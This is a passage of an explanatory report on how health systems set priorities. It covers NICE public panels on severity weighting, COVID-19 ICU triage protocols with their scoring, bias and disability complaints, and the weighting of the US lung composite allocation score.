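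A panel can sometimes help explain a survey's results. Hayes and colleagues were unsure why the median weight fell for the most severely ill. They suggested that respondents may have doubted whether a small gain would help someone so unwell. Participants in the 2025 panel raised a similar doubt about two extra months with pancreatic cancer. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the mean weight did not fall.

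It is harder to say how much deliberation itself changes people's views. The Social Agency describes changes of mind but does not count them, and it had no comparison group that received the same information without discussing it. Researchers could learn more by giving panel members the person trade-off questions before the first workshop and again after the last.

### How far can a small panel be trusted?

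A small panel is a poor way to estimate public opinion, which is a separate problem from whether a few unelected people should have any special say. If the Council's members had been a random sample, their 15 to 10 vote on inequality would be compatible with anything from about 39% to 79% of the public agreeing with the majority after a similar meeting. Their 24 to 2 vote on severity would suggest at least 75%. NICE Listens recruits for variety, in the hope of hearing most of the important reasons, and doesn't claim to measure such percentages. For its purpose, missing a group of people matters more than having few participants.

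The 2025 panel lacked people close to death, who could not reasonably be expected to attend workshops for nine weeks. This was a serious gap because many participants assumed that such people would rather have good palliative care than a few more weeks of life, and opposed extra weight for life-extending drugs partly for that reason. The Social Agency interviewed patients' organisations beforehand and wrote profiles of imaginary patients to help fill the gap, but neither the interviews nor the profiles could show that the participants were right about what dying people want.

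Losing seven participants did less damage than might be expected. Three left because the topic didn't interest them, and four because of work, caring responsibilities, illness or bereavement. The share of participants with a disability or long-term condition stayed at 57%, but all three participants from White non-British backgrounds left, as did three of the six with household incomes above £60,000.

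NICE chose the questions, which gave it influence that participants might not have noticed. It kept its cost-effectiveness threshold off the agenda, although the threshold affects far more decisions than the modifier does. One participant complained that "a large amount of information was being left out" to keep things simple. But an outside company ran the workshops, the experts disagreed with one another, and participants criticised NICE's weights and its ignorance of who loses out. Seventeen of the 20 who completed a final questionnaire thought the workshops fair and balanced. The steering group consisted of NICE staff and lay representatives, which was a weaker safeguard than the oversight group for NICE's 2023 dialogue on its priorities. The head of the Academy of Medical Sciences chaired that group, and its members came from universities, charities and industry, according to Thinks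 Insight & Strategy, which ran the dialogue.

Confident speakers can also sway a group. Some participants in 2021 thought that certain people had dominated discussions, though most said they had been able to express their views. In 2025, 18 of the 20 who answered said they could contribute as much as they wanted. These ratings suggest that most people could speak, but they are weaker evidence that people felt free to disagree. The Council's move from an even split to unanimity against weighting the QALY could reflect good arguments, conformity or both. It is impossible to tell which from the vote totals, but private votes with written reasons would help.

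### From reasons to a specification

Only half of the 20 people who answered in 2025 believed that their contribution would affect NICE's decisions. In response to the dialogue, NICE said it would not immediately change the modifier. It is following up with a large survey, and recommended that this test whether weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. This order is sensible because the panel has shown which considerations the survey should cover, such as the size of the gain from treatment.

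Baker and colleagues propose studying public values at three levels: general principles, policies, and choices between particular patients. Someone might support helping the worst-off in principle, reject a policy that does so, and then choose the worse-off patient in most cases. Researchers who asked at only one level would miss the conflict. Baker and colleagues accept that comparing the levels may not produce a single answer, but an institution that did so could explain which of the public's views it had followed and why.

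The panels' clearest contributions so far are reasons for an automated allocator to give weight to severity, to how much a treatment helps, and to prevention. The panels also suggest limits, such as not making healthier people worse off merely to narrow a gap in health. Engineers could turn some of these into tests of a system's decisions. But whether Nora or Walter got the bed depended on whether a severity point was worth 0.6 or 0.7 of a point for life-years, and none of NICE's panels has come close to settling such a number.

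## How did pandemic triage protocols decide who would be treated first?

NICE's panels could give reasons without choosing between patients, but a hospital with one ventilator and three patients needs a triage protocol to decide who gets it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most American protocols ranked patients mainly by an organ failure score. They differed in how they treated age and disability, and in whether they considered how long a patient would live after recovering.

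### The SOFA score

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score measures how badly six body systems are failing. Doctors give 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain, so the total runs from 0 (best) to 24. Most of the points are based on routine measurements, such as blood pressure and creatinine levels. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The points for the brain are based on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which tests whether a patient can open their eyes, speak and move.

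Doctors developed the score to monitor intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, not to predict who would survive (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025, *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*). Patients with higher scores do die more often, though. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) covers 111,885 intensive-care stays by 95,549 Black and White patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The table sorts those stays into the four score bands used in a widely copied protocol from Pittsburgh.

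| SOFA score | Points in the Pittsburgh protocol | Share of stays | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 68% | 4% |
| 6–8 | 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 9–11 | 3 | 8% | 24% |
| 12 or more | 4 | 4% | 50% |

### Three patients and one bed

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* is a model policy dated 3 April 2020. According to Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Pittsburgh framework or were about to. Hospitals were to use the policy only if a regional authority had declared an emergency and critical care was about to run out despite every effort to add capacity. A triage officer who was not treating any of the patients would then score them.

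Patients get 1 to 4 points based on their SOFA score, which measures organ failure. Those likely to die within five years even if they recover get two more points, or four if they are likely to die within one year. Patients with the lowest totals are treated first.

| | Maya, 35 | Luis, 58 | Ruth, 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Points for SOFA score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Condition that limits life expectancy | None | None | Heart failure, under five years |
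| Points for that condition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Priority group | Red | Red | Red |

A hospital that ranks patients by their totals gives the bed to Luis. Maya and Ruth are tied on 3 points, and a second bed would go to Maya because she is younger.

But hospitals could also sort patients into three groups: red for totals of 1 to 3, orange for 4 and 5, and yellow for 6 to 8. All three patients are then red, so the hospital first uses age to break the tie, in bands of 12–40, 41–60, 61–75 and over 75. Maya gets the only bed because of her age band, although her organs are failing the most. The hospital compares the totals again only if patients are still tied after it has considered age and any priority for health workers, and it settles any remaining ties by lottery.

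The University of Pittsburgh called both methods reasonable and let each hospital choose. Grouping patients by score prevents tiny differences in a barely tested score from deciding who lives, while using total scores avoids arbitrary cut-offs. Both are sensible arguments about measurement, but a hospital could easily overlook that its choice also changes how much age counts.

The points also create a less obvious tradeoff, because they rise evenly from band to band while the death rates don't. In Miller and colleagues' records, two points separate a 4% risk of death from a 24% risk, and also a 12% risk from a 50% risk. A life expectancy of under five years also adds two points, so it can cancel out a survival advantage of about 21 percentage points among the less sick patients and about 38 among the sickest. The University of Pittsburgh gives no reason for this difference, which is probably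 a side effect of using whole numbers.

### Exclusions, age limits and frailty

The Pittsburgh protocol kept every patient eligible. Its drafters thought that excluding groups in advance would make people feel that their lives were "not worth saving" and would be too rigid when the number of free ventilators could change daily. Some older plans did exclude people. Alabama's 2010 criteria allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or moderate to severe dementia, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020).

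Italian doctors faced the problem first. In March 2020 the country's society of intensive-care doctors published *Clinical Ethics Recommendations for the Allocation of Intensive Care Treatments* (Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues, 2020). It recommended favouring patients with a better chance of survival and more years ahead of them, and dropping "first come, first served" if intensive care filled up completely. Vergano and colleagues wrote that an age limit "may ultimately need to be set", but did not suggest one. They also told doctors to consider other illnesses and how well patients functioned beforehand, partly because frail older patients would need a bed for longer. Length of stay matters because refusing one patient who needs a ventilator for four weeks can save two who need it for two weeks each. But because the recommendations included no points or cut-offs, two hospitals could both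 follow them and treat the same 75-year-old differently.

In England, NICE's *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) told hospitals to assess every adult's frailty on admission with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). Its flow chart separated patients who scored below 5 from those who scored 5 or more, and one possible outcome was "Critical care not considered appropriate". Someone who needs help managing money or doing heavy housework would usually score at least 5. Needing this help can be a sign of declining health in an 85-year-old, but an autistic 30-year-old may need the same help and be perfectly fit.

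The National Autistic Society raised this in an email to NICE on 23 March, *Important clarification re: rapid guideline on critical care*, just after the weekend when the guideline appeared. Two days later NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a learning disability, autism or a stable long-term disability such as cerebral palsy, and to assess these patients individually instead. NICE (2020) clarified the flow chart again on 31 March. Mencap (2020), a charity for people with learning disabilities, understood the revised guidance to rule out the scale for anyone under 65. NICE had fixed the error quickly but had not given doctors another tool for assessing these patients.

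Quebec and Ontario considered only a patient's risk of dying within 12 months. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of triage, which would begin when demand reached about twice normal capacity. At the mildest level, hospitals would not start intensive care for patients whose risk was above 80%. The limit would fall to 50% and then to 30% as the shortage worsened. Ruth's heart failure would count against her only if it made her likely to die within the year.

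### The disability complaints

American disability groups filed nearly a dozen complaints about state triage plans, according to the Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020). The complaints went to the civil rights office of HHS, the federal department that had rejected Oregon's list in 1992.

Alabama agreed within days to remove its 2010 criteria from its websites and not to use similar ones again. Pennsylvania's guidelines had listed specific impairments that would lower a patient's priority. Less than two weeks after the complaint of 3 April, the state removed the list and required an individual assessment of each patient (HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020)).

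Tennessee went further in June. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) reports that the state dropped its list of excluded conditions and stopped considering long-term life expectancy, so that only the risk of imminent death would count. Hospitals could no longer lower a patient's priority because age or disability meant they would need a ventilator longer, which rules out much of the Italian argument about length of stay. Hospitals also had to let patients keep their own ventilators and adjust SOFA scores where a disability distorted them. For example, a fully conscious person who can't speak loses four of the 15 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds two points to their SOFA score for a reason unrelated to their chance of survival.

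HHS closed all three cases without finding that a state had broken the law, so they are weak precedents. They also combine two objections. The first is that a protocol gets the facts wrong, for example by treating a patient's silence as a sign of brain failure. Better measurement can fix that. The second is that a protocol shouldn't count a shorter life expectancy against someone even if the estimate is accurate, so better prediction wouldn't resolve this objection.

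The Pittsburgh group came to accept the second objection in part. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) dropped the points for a life expectancy under five years, so a patient expected to live three more years would rank equally with one expected to live 30. The group made the change because disability and poverty shorten many people's lives, and counting the lost years against them would disadvantage them again. This is a serious argument, but acting on it means a hospital may give up 27 years of someone's life to avoid the unfairness. Persad and colleagues, who included prognosis among their principles, would count those years. The Pittsburgh group also kept the four points for patients likely to die within a year, and choosing that cutoff is a value judgement too.

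### How well did the score predict death?

SOFA predicted deaths less accurately among the patients a triage officer would have to choose between than among intensive care patients in general. A common test of a score is how often it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, and a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. In general intensive care, SOFA is right about 73–79% of the time for most ethnic groups, according to *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*. But a triage officer has to choose among patients who all need life support, many of them with the same disease. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 such patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. At the ten hospitals they set aside for testing, SOFA was right 54% of the time, and New York's three SOFA tiers were right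 51% of the time.

Adding age raised this to 62%, which is still poor. SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. Hermsen and colleagues calculated that ten years of age added as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points, which gives a simple formula:

Risk score = SOFA score + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Maya scores 13.4, Luis 17.4 and Ruth 17.5. Maya therefore has the best predicted chance of survival, although SOFA alone put her last.

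After HHS issued guidance on discrimination in 2020, many states removed age from their triage protocols or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, since the guidance wasn't binding, no court tested it, and the law allows more use of age than of race or disability. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to save the most lives. The argument for using age as a tie-breaker is different, and rests on younger people having lived fewer years. A protocol that uses age in both ways should state this, because it counts age twice, for different reasons.

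SOFA was also less accurate for Black patients. In Miller and colleagues' records, 2.7% of Black patients' stays in the best SOFA band ended in death, compared with 3.8% of White patients' stays. Within the same hospital, Black patients in that band had 35% lower odds of dying than White patients. Part of the problem was that SOFA adds points for high creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black people than in White people whose kidneys work equally well.

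Miller and colleagues estimated how many Black patients this would harm if a hospital had beds only for the best band. They raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, which made the adjusted odds of death equal for the Black and White patients who would get a bed. They counted the additional 2,601 stays that then qualified, 15.6% of all Black patients' stays, as wrongly deprioritised.

That figure is probably too high. By the study's counts, 9.4% of those 2,601 stays ended in death, more than twice the rate in the band the patients would join. Among white patients with the same scores, who would still be left out, 11.1% of stays ended in death. The gap of 1.7 percentage points is a good reason to rank the Black patients somewhat higher, but it doesn't show that all of them belonged in the top band.

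The bias itself appears in other data. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group and were particularly inaccurate for African American and Hispanic patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 patients in Yale's hospital system, Black patients were more likely than White patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. This is weaker evidence of bias, since a group can have higher scores because it is sicker. In Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients' periods on life support ended in death, while SOFA predicted 13.6%. Adding age lowered the prediction only to 13.4%.

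### Correcting the score

A separate cut-off for Black patients would be the most direct correction, but Hermsen and colleagues think that legal and political objections rule it out, and they would rather repair the prediction itself. The Pittsburgh group suggested replacing SOFA with LAPS2, another severity score that appears more accurate and less biased. Its 2021 protocol also takes a point off for essential workers in high-risk jobs, and another for people from the most deprived neighbourhoods. (Miller and colleagues mention a different idea, which is to reserve some beds for disadvantaged areas.)

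Suppose the new severity score puts Maya, Luis and Ruth in the same bands as SOFA did. Ruth's heart failure no longer counts, so she has 1 point and gets the bed ahead of Luis with 2 and Maya with 3. But if Maya drives a bus and lives in a very deprived neighbourhood, her score drops by two points to tie with Ruth's, and she gets the bed because she is younger. So each of the three patients can get the bed under some version of the protocol. A programmer would also find that someone with 1 point who qualifies for both deductions scores −1, on a scale that is supposed to run from 1 to 8.

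The Pittsburgh group justified the neighbourhood deduction partly by the bias in severity scores and partly by the unjust conditions that make poor people sicker. It would be better to keep these reasons separate, because if a more accurate score removed the bias, the institution would have to decide whether the second reason alone justified deducting a whole point.

### What the public said

The Pittsburgh protocol drew on public forums that Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues held in Maryland years before the pandemic. The University of Pittsburgh reports that participants supported giving some priority to people who had lived through fewer of life's stages. Participants supported the principles, but the forums evidently did not settle the cut-offs. Maryland's own framework came out of the same project, yet its best SOFA band went up to 8, while Pittsburgh's stopped at 5. In Miller and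 colleagues' records, 88% of stays would fall in Maryland's best band and 68% in Pittsburgh's.

Canadian researchers asked the public about Quebec's and Ontario's protocols in 2022. They recruited 60 people, none of whom worked in health care, and 47 took part after bad weather cut off some people's internet. The participants had a full day of training with experts and, a week later, a half-day discussion.

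Bouthillier and colleagues report that many participants at first avoided choosing who should be treated first by saying that the government should provide more beds. One proposed leaving the choice to artificial intelligence to avoid bias, saying "we put that in the machine and then we let it go", though the machine would still have needed a rule. Once the organisers insisted on a choice, most participants supported having a protocol and saving as many lives as possible, but also wanted to protect groups that this would disadvantage. They disagreed about whether Indigenous people should get priority and whether people who had refused a vaccine should lose it. Participants also wanted governments to write the rules into law before the next crisis.

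*What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* (Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes what the same 47 people thought of tie-breakers.

| Tie-breaker | Participants' view | Typical reasons | Use in the protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of life | Preferred | Younger people should get to live through the later stages | Quebec |
| Health workers exposed to the virus | Moderately acceptable | They could go on to save others | Quebec |
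| Lottery | Last resort | Gives everyone the same chance, but feels callous | Quebec, after the others; Ontario, on its own |
| Social value | Least acceptable | Subjective, and could lead to discrimination | Neither |

Ontario's only tie-breaker was a lottery, which participants wanted to leave until last. Several people had warmed to it between the two sessions because it was the only option that couldn't discriminate. Others still found it inhuman, and one thought it made sense in practice but "ethically it would be too hurtful".

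Quebec's rule for health workers was closer to what participants wanted, but the province justified it as reciprocity, meaning that society owes something to people who took risks for others. Participants gave that argument little support and cared more about the lives these workers might save. The reason affects who qualifies. A nurse who will be too ill to return to work has a claim based on reciprocity but not on saving others' lives. In 2020 the Pittsburgh group favoured people who were vital to the pandemic response, but in 2021 it switched to reciprocity.

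These results come from 47 participants, so they can't show what most Canadians think. Support for putting the young first is common but not universal. Calderon Ramirez and colleagues mention an English deliberation whose participants rejected age-based arguments of this kind because some people flourish late in life and older people are still useful.

### How often did hospitals use the protocols?

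Hospitals seem to have very rarely used these scores to refuse care. Many health systems had to operate under crisis standards in a broad sense, for instance by changing how they staffed beds. But none of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated its triage protocol or ran out of ventilators in the two years to March 2022. Miller and colleagues report that Los Angeles County came close to activating its protocol. Quebec and Ontario had not used their protocols when the public discussed them in 2022.

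Hospitals still rationed care without a score. The worst-hit hospitals in northern Italy ran short of intensive-care beds and had to choose who got them. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wrote in its *Module 3 Report* that "we coped, but only just", and that some patients did not get the care they would usually have received. Because hospitals so rarely activated the protocols, nearly all the evidence about them comes from studies that apply the rules to patients who were treated. These studies can show whom a rule would have ranked last, but not whether exhausted staff would have followed it.

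### Did the emergency excuse the process?

Small groups of experts wrote many of these rules in days or weeks. NICE acknowledged that it could not follow its standard process. The University of California's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) describes its drafting as "careful" and fast, and promises revisions in response to public feedback.

The case for accepting such rules is that without a protocol, beds go to whoever arrives first or whomever a tired doctor favours, and nobody can check the reasons afterwards. Vergano and colleagues wanted to make the criteria explicit and to relieve doctors of some of the responsibility. This is a good argument for having a temporary rule, but a weaker one for the particular rule chosen, especially when the people affected can't challenge it. Under the Pittsburgh protocol, families could appeal the calculation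 of a score but not the scoring system.

The usual reply is that these questions were foreseeable. The Pittsburgh protocol built on a framework from 2009, Alabama's exclusions dated from 2010, the first results of the Maryland forums appeared in 2014, and New York published its guidelines in 2015. Experts could not have known how COVID-19 would affect survival at each SOFA score. But whether age should break ties, or whether a disabled person's shorter life expectancy should count, did not depend on the virus. The National Autistic Society saw the problem with the frailty scale without new data, and NICE could have learned of it beforehand by consulting the society.

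The reply is right about most of the value judgements, but time to prepare was not enough. Alabama had ten years to reconsider its criteria and still had them online in 2020. Maryland, by contrast, asked the public before there was a crisis. This approach also has limits, because the Canadian discussions showed that people find it hard to take such choices seriously in advance.

An emergency can therefore justify a provisional rule, provided that someone reviews it soon and listens to the people it ranks low. NICE made its main correction within days, while the Pittsburgh group took a year to replace its points. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* still recommended a national framework for allocating intensive care, with clear triggers and "comprehensive engagement with the public". Germany's Constitutional Court has ruled on who has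 the authority to make such a rule. Developers of an automated allocator would have less excuse for haste than the doctors of 2020, because they can consult the groups that a rule would rank low before a shortage begins.

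## How were the weights in the US lung allocation score chosen?

A computer has used the composite allocation score (CAS) to rank candidates for donor lungs across the United States since March 2023, whereas hospitals hardly ever activated their pandemic triage scores. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting lists, chose the CAS weights. It first asked transplant professionals and patients what mattered to them, then simulated the effects of different weights.

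### A cliff at 250 miles

Under the old rules, the computer divided the country into six zones around the donor's hospital, with boundaries at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 nautical miles. It offered the lung to every suitable patient in the nearest zone before anyone in the next. It also divided the zones by age and blood type, which made 36 classes in all. Within a class, it ranked most patients by their lung allocation score (LAS), which ran from 0 to 100. The LAS combined a patient's expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant, and gave twice as much weight to survival without one.

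Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* that distance had no importance within a zone and infinite importance between zones. A patient 251 miles away with an LAS of 90, who was probably close to death, therefore ranked behind a patient 200 miles away with an LAS of 50.

They also worked out how much distance counted on average. Revealed-preference analysis usually infers what people value from the choices they make, but Stewart and colleagues applied it to 6,466 rankings that the computer had produced for adult donors' lungs in 2018. They looked for a simple formula that would put patients in nearly the same order. For adult patients, it was:

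Score = (0.040 × LAS) − (0.007 × miles) + 1.008 if the blood type is identical to the donor's, or − 1.008 if it is only compatible

If both patients have the donor's blood type, the nearer one scores 2.0 − 1.4 + 1.008 = 1.608 and the sicker one scores 3.6 − 1.757 + 1.008 = 2.851. The formula removes the cliff and puts the sicker patient first, although it generally followed the old order closely. It treats 25 LAS points as equal to about 143 miles.

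The most distant patient in the data was 4,415 miles away, so distance could change a score by up to 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the LAS, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age. Distance made up 81% of the total. James Alcorn of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the organisation that operated the OPTN, recalls in UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* that many people "were shocked". But the percentage depends on how far away the furthest patient is. If no one had been more than 1,000 miles away, the same formula would have given distance a share of about 48%, though each mile would still have changed the score by the same amount.

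### Pairwise comparisons

In the summer of 2020 the committee asked the transplant community what the weights should be. It used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by Thomas Saaty. Participants compare two attributes at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely). For example, a participant might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival after the transplant and four times as much as a short distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance.

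| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The geometric mean here is the cube root of the three entries multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their sum, 3.58, gives the weights.

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as distance, urgency should count six times as much as distance, not four. Saaty's consistency check measures the size of such errors:

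1. Multiply the entries in the urgency row by the weights and add them up: (1 × 0.558) + (2 × 0.320) + (4 × 0.122) = 1.69.
2. Divide by urgency's own weight: 1.69 ÷ 0.558 = 3.02. Perfectly consistent answers about three attributes would give exactly 3.
3. Calculate the consistency index: (3.02 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.01.
4. Divide by 0.58, the average index for random answers. The result is about 0.02, and the usual limit is 0.10.

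If the same person had said that distance matters twice as much as urgency, the ratio would be 0.63, and an analyst would ask them to reconsider their answers. The check detects contradictions, but it can't detect that someone misunderstood the question if their answers are consistent.

The lung exercise drew 196 people. They gave a weight of 10% to placement efficiency, which covers the cost and difficulty of moving a lung over a distance, according to OPTN (2020). They gave 22% to being under 18, up from 4% under the old rules. Participants gave urgency and survival after transplant about equal weight, while committee members, who had also done the exercise, gave urgency three times as much.

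### What the answers meant in miles

UNOS staff then showed the committee what these weights implied. The table, from OPTN's minutes of 21 October 2020, gives the number of miles that would cancel out each difference between two patients.

| Difference between two patients | Old rules | Committee's answers | Community's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day less of expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27.2 |
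| One day more of expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.5 |
| One LAS point | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |

One member found the figures "unsettling" and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Two days later the members repeated the exercise. Several tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but the result favoured urgency by 2.2 to 1, because the method combines all the comparisons at once. The weight on placement efficiency fell to 6%, so a difference of 15 LAS points would be enough to send a lung across the country. One member doubted that the committee really wanted this, according to OPTN's minutes of 23 October 2020. Others worried that small hospitals could not afford so many long flights. The committee decided to have several sets of weights simulated before choosing.

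### The cost of a weight

Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, compared six sets of weights with the old rules. Their simulation used data on patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019 to predict who would be offered a lung, who would accept and who would die. The last two columns come from *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), the briefing for the OPTN's board.

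| Weight on waiting-list survival, compared with survival after transplant | Placement efficiency | Waiting-list deaths | Recipients who died within two years | Median distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Equal | 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Equal | 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 |
| Equal | 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| Double | 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |
| Double | 15% | 236 | 24.07% | 288 |
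| Double | 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 |

In the simulation, with equal survival weights, raising the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 20% shortens the median distance by 117 miles and adds 20 deaths on the waiting list. A committee member can judge that tradeoff more easily than whether efficiency should get 10% or 20%. Every option prevents at least 155 of the 435 deaths, and the best prevents 49 more than the worst. The share of lungs likely to travel by air falls from 81% to between 69% and 79%, even though median distances rise, because more lungs stay very close to the donor.

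The committee gave equal weight to survival before and after transplant, and 10% to efficiency. Compared with doubling the weight on waiting-list survival, this meant 29 more waiting-list deaths and a slightly longer median distance, but the share of recipients who died within two years was 0.27 percentage points lower, or about 14 people among roughly 5,080 transplants. Miller and Alcorn report that the chosen weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant, but in these averages the added waiting-list deaths outnumber the post-transplant deaths avoided. Miller and Alcorn may have counted survival differently.

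A better argument for the committee's choice is that the simulation followed recipients for only two years, while the new score covers five years of survival. The simulation could therefore have missed much of the benefit of choosing patients who would live longer. The community had also asked for equal weights.

### From weights to a score

Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every attribute. The computer multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. In Miller and Alcorn's example, a patient rated 75.608 for urgency gets 25% of that, or 18.902 points.

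| Attribute | Maximum points | Committee's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (urgency) | 25 | Participants wanted about a quarter for each kind of survival |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | The same |
| Blood type, antibodies that rule out many donors, and height | 5 each | In simulations, a weight above 10% for blood type risked overcorrecting |
| Under 18 | 20 | Participants' answers; a higher weight barely raised children's simulated transplant rates |
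| Past living organ donor | 5 | Participants wanted about 12%, but such patients are very rare |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | Participants' answers; fewer simulated deaths than at 15% or 20% |

The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) gives another reason for the 10%: it produced the smallest differences in transplant rates between regions.

The committee gave past donors five points, a compromise between the community's answers and the view of members who wanted to give them no priority. Ten of 15 members held that view in one informal poll, and some asked why donating a kidney should earn someone priority for a lung when other good deeds did not.

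The new score has a sharp cutoff of its own, because a patient who joins the list at 17 gets 20 points for being under 18 and one who joins at 18 gets none. Those 20 points equal 80% of the full range for urgency. Most members defended the priority with the "fair innings" argument, that children have had less life than adults. One asked how a hospital could justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who was close to death. Another replied that a match is more likely to involve a 17-year-old and several much older adults. That is a good reason to expect few such cases, but it doesn't justify the result when one occurs.

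### Results since 2023

The early results were mostly in the direction the simulation predicted. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews studies that found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no drop in short-term survival after transplant. Access seems to have improved for short patients, women and some patients with antibodies that make them hard to match. Comparisons with earlier years can't fully separate the effect of the score from other changes in transplant medicine.

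Access to donor lungs still varies by region. RT Magazine describes a study of 3,917 candidates at 61 hospitals, in which patients in the western United States had fewer donor lungs effectively available to them than patients in parts of the Midwest and South.

The clearest failure concerned patients with type O blood, who can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit almost anyone. The old rules protected these patients by offering each lung first, within each zone, to patients with the donor's blood type. The committee replaced this with points for the patient's blood type, according to OPTN's minutes of 13 August 2020. In Valapour and colleagues' simulation, type O patients rose from 45.6% of recipients to about 51%.

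In practice, type O patients were at a disadvantage, probably because patients of other blood types could now outrank them for type O lungs. The committee seems to have given them too little weight after worrying that blood type would count for too much. The OPTN adjusted the rule in September 2023. Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, wrote in June 2026 that type O patients were still waiting longer and that the correction may have been incomplete. The comment appears under *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN. The 2026 review also lists blood group O among the remaining disparities.

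### Who answered

Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of the participants in the lung exercise. Patients, a category that included relatives and donors, made up 31%. Two-thirds of this second group had already had a transplant or were related to someone who had. Only about ten people were waiting for an organ or had a relative who was. Many of the patients came from the Washington area, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

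Professionals dominated the kidney exercise even more. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people took part.

| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
| Patients, relatives and donors | 10% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% |
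| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

Participants put medical urgency first and placement efficiency last. They were split over whether to rank children or past living donors higher. Larkin notes that the weights varied between groups. In the lung exercise, for example, staff of organ procurement organisations, who recover organs and arrange their transport, ranked past living donors highest and gave efficiency more weight than other groups did. They put hard-to-match patients last, possibly because matching them can mean sending blood samples across the country.

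Larkin also calculated the kidney results with all six groups counting equally, so that hospital staff would not outvote everyone else. But this gives about four members of the public as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals. It also assumes the six groups are the right ones. Splitting patients into people still waiting and people with a working transplant would double their influence relative to each other group without adding anyone.

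### Do the comparisons measure values?

Whether urgency should matter more than distance depends on how many days and how many miles are involved. The committee member who was unsettled by the exchange rates had found this out, as had several participants in the kidney exercise, who commented that distance should count more for lower-quality kidneys, which are more likely to fail after a long journey. Four days into that exercise, staff changed the description of a "very nearby" patient to make clear that the alternative was a very long flight away.

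A change in the lung score shows how much the missing amounts matter. The exercise asked about survival for one year after a transplant. Almost everyone survives the first year, so many participants commented that longer survival mattered more, and the committee extended the measure to five years. It kept the maximum at 25 points. If those points are spread evenly, each day of survival was worth about 0.068 points under the one-year measure but only 0.014 under the five-year measure, a fall of four-fifths.

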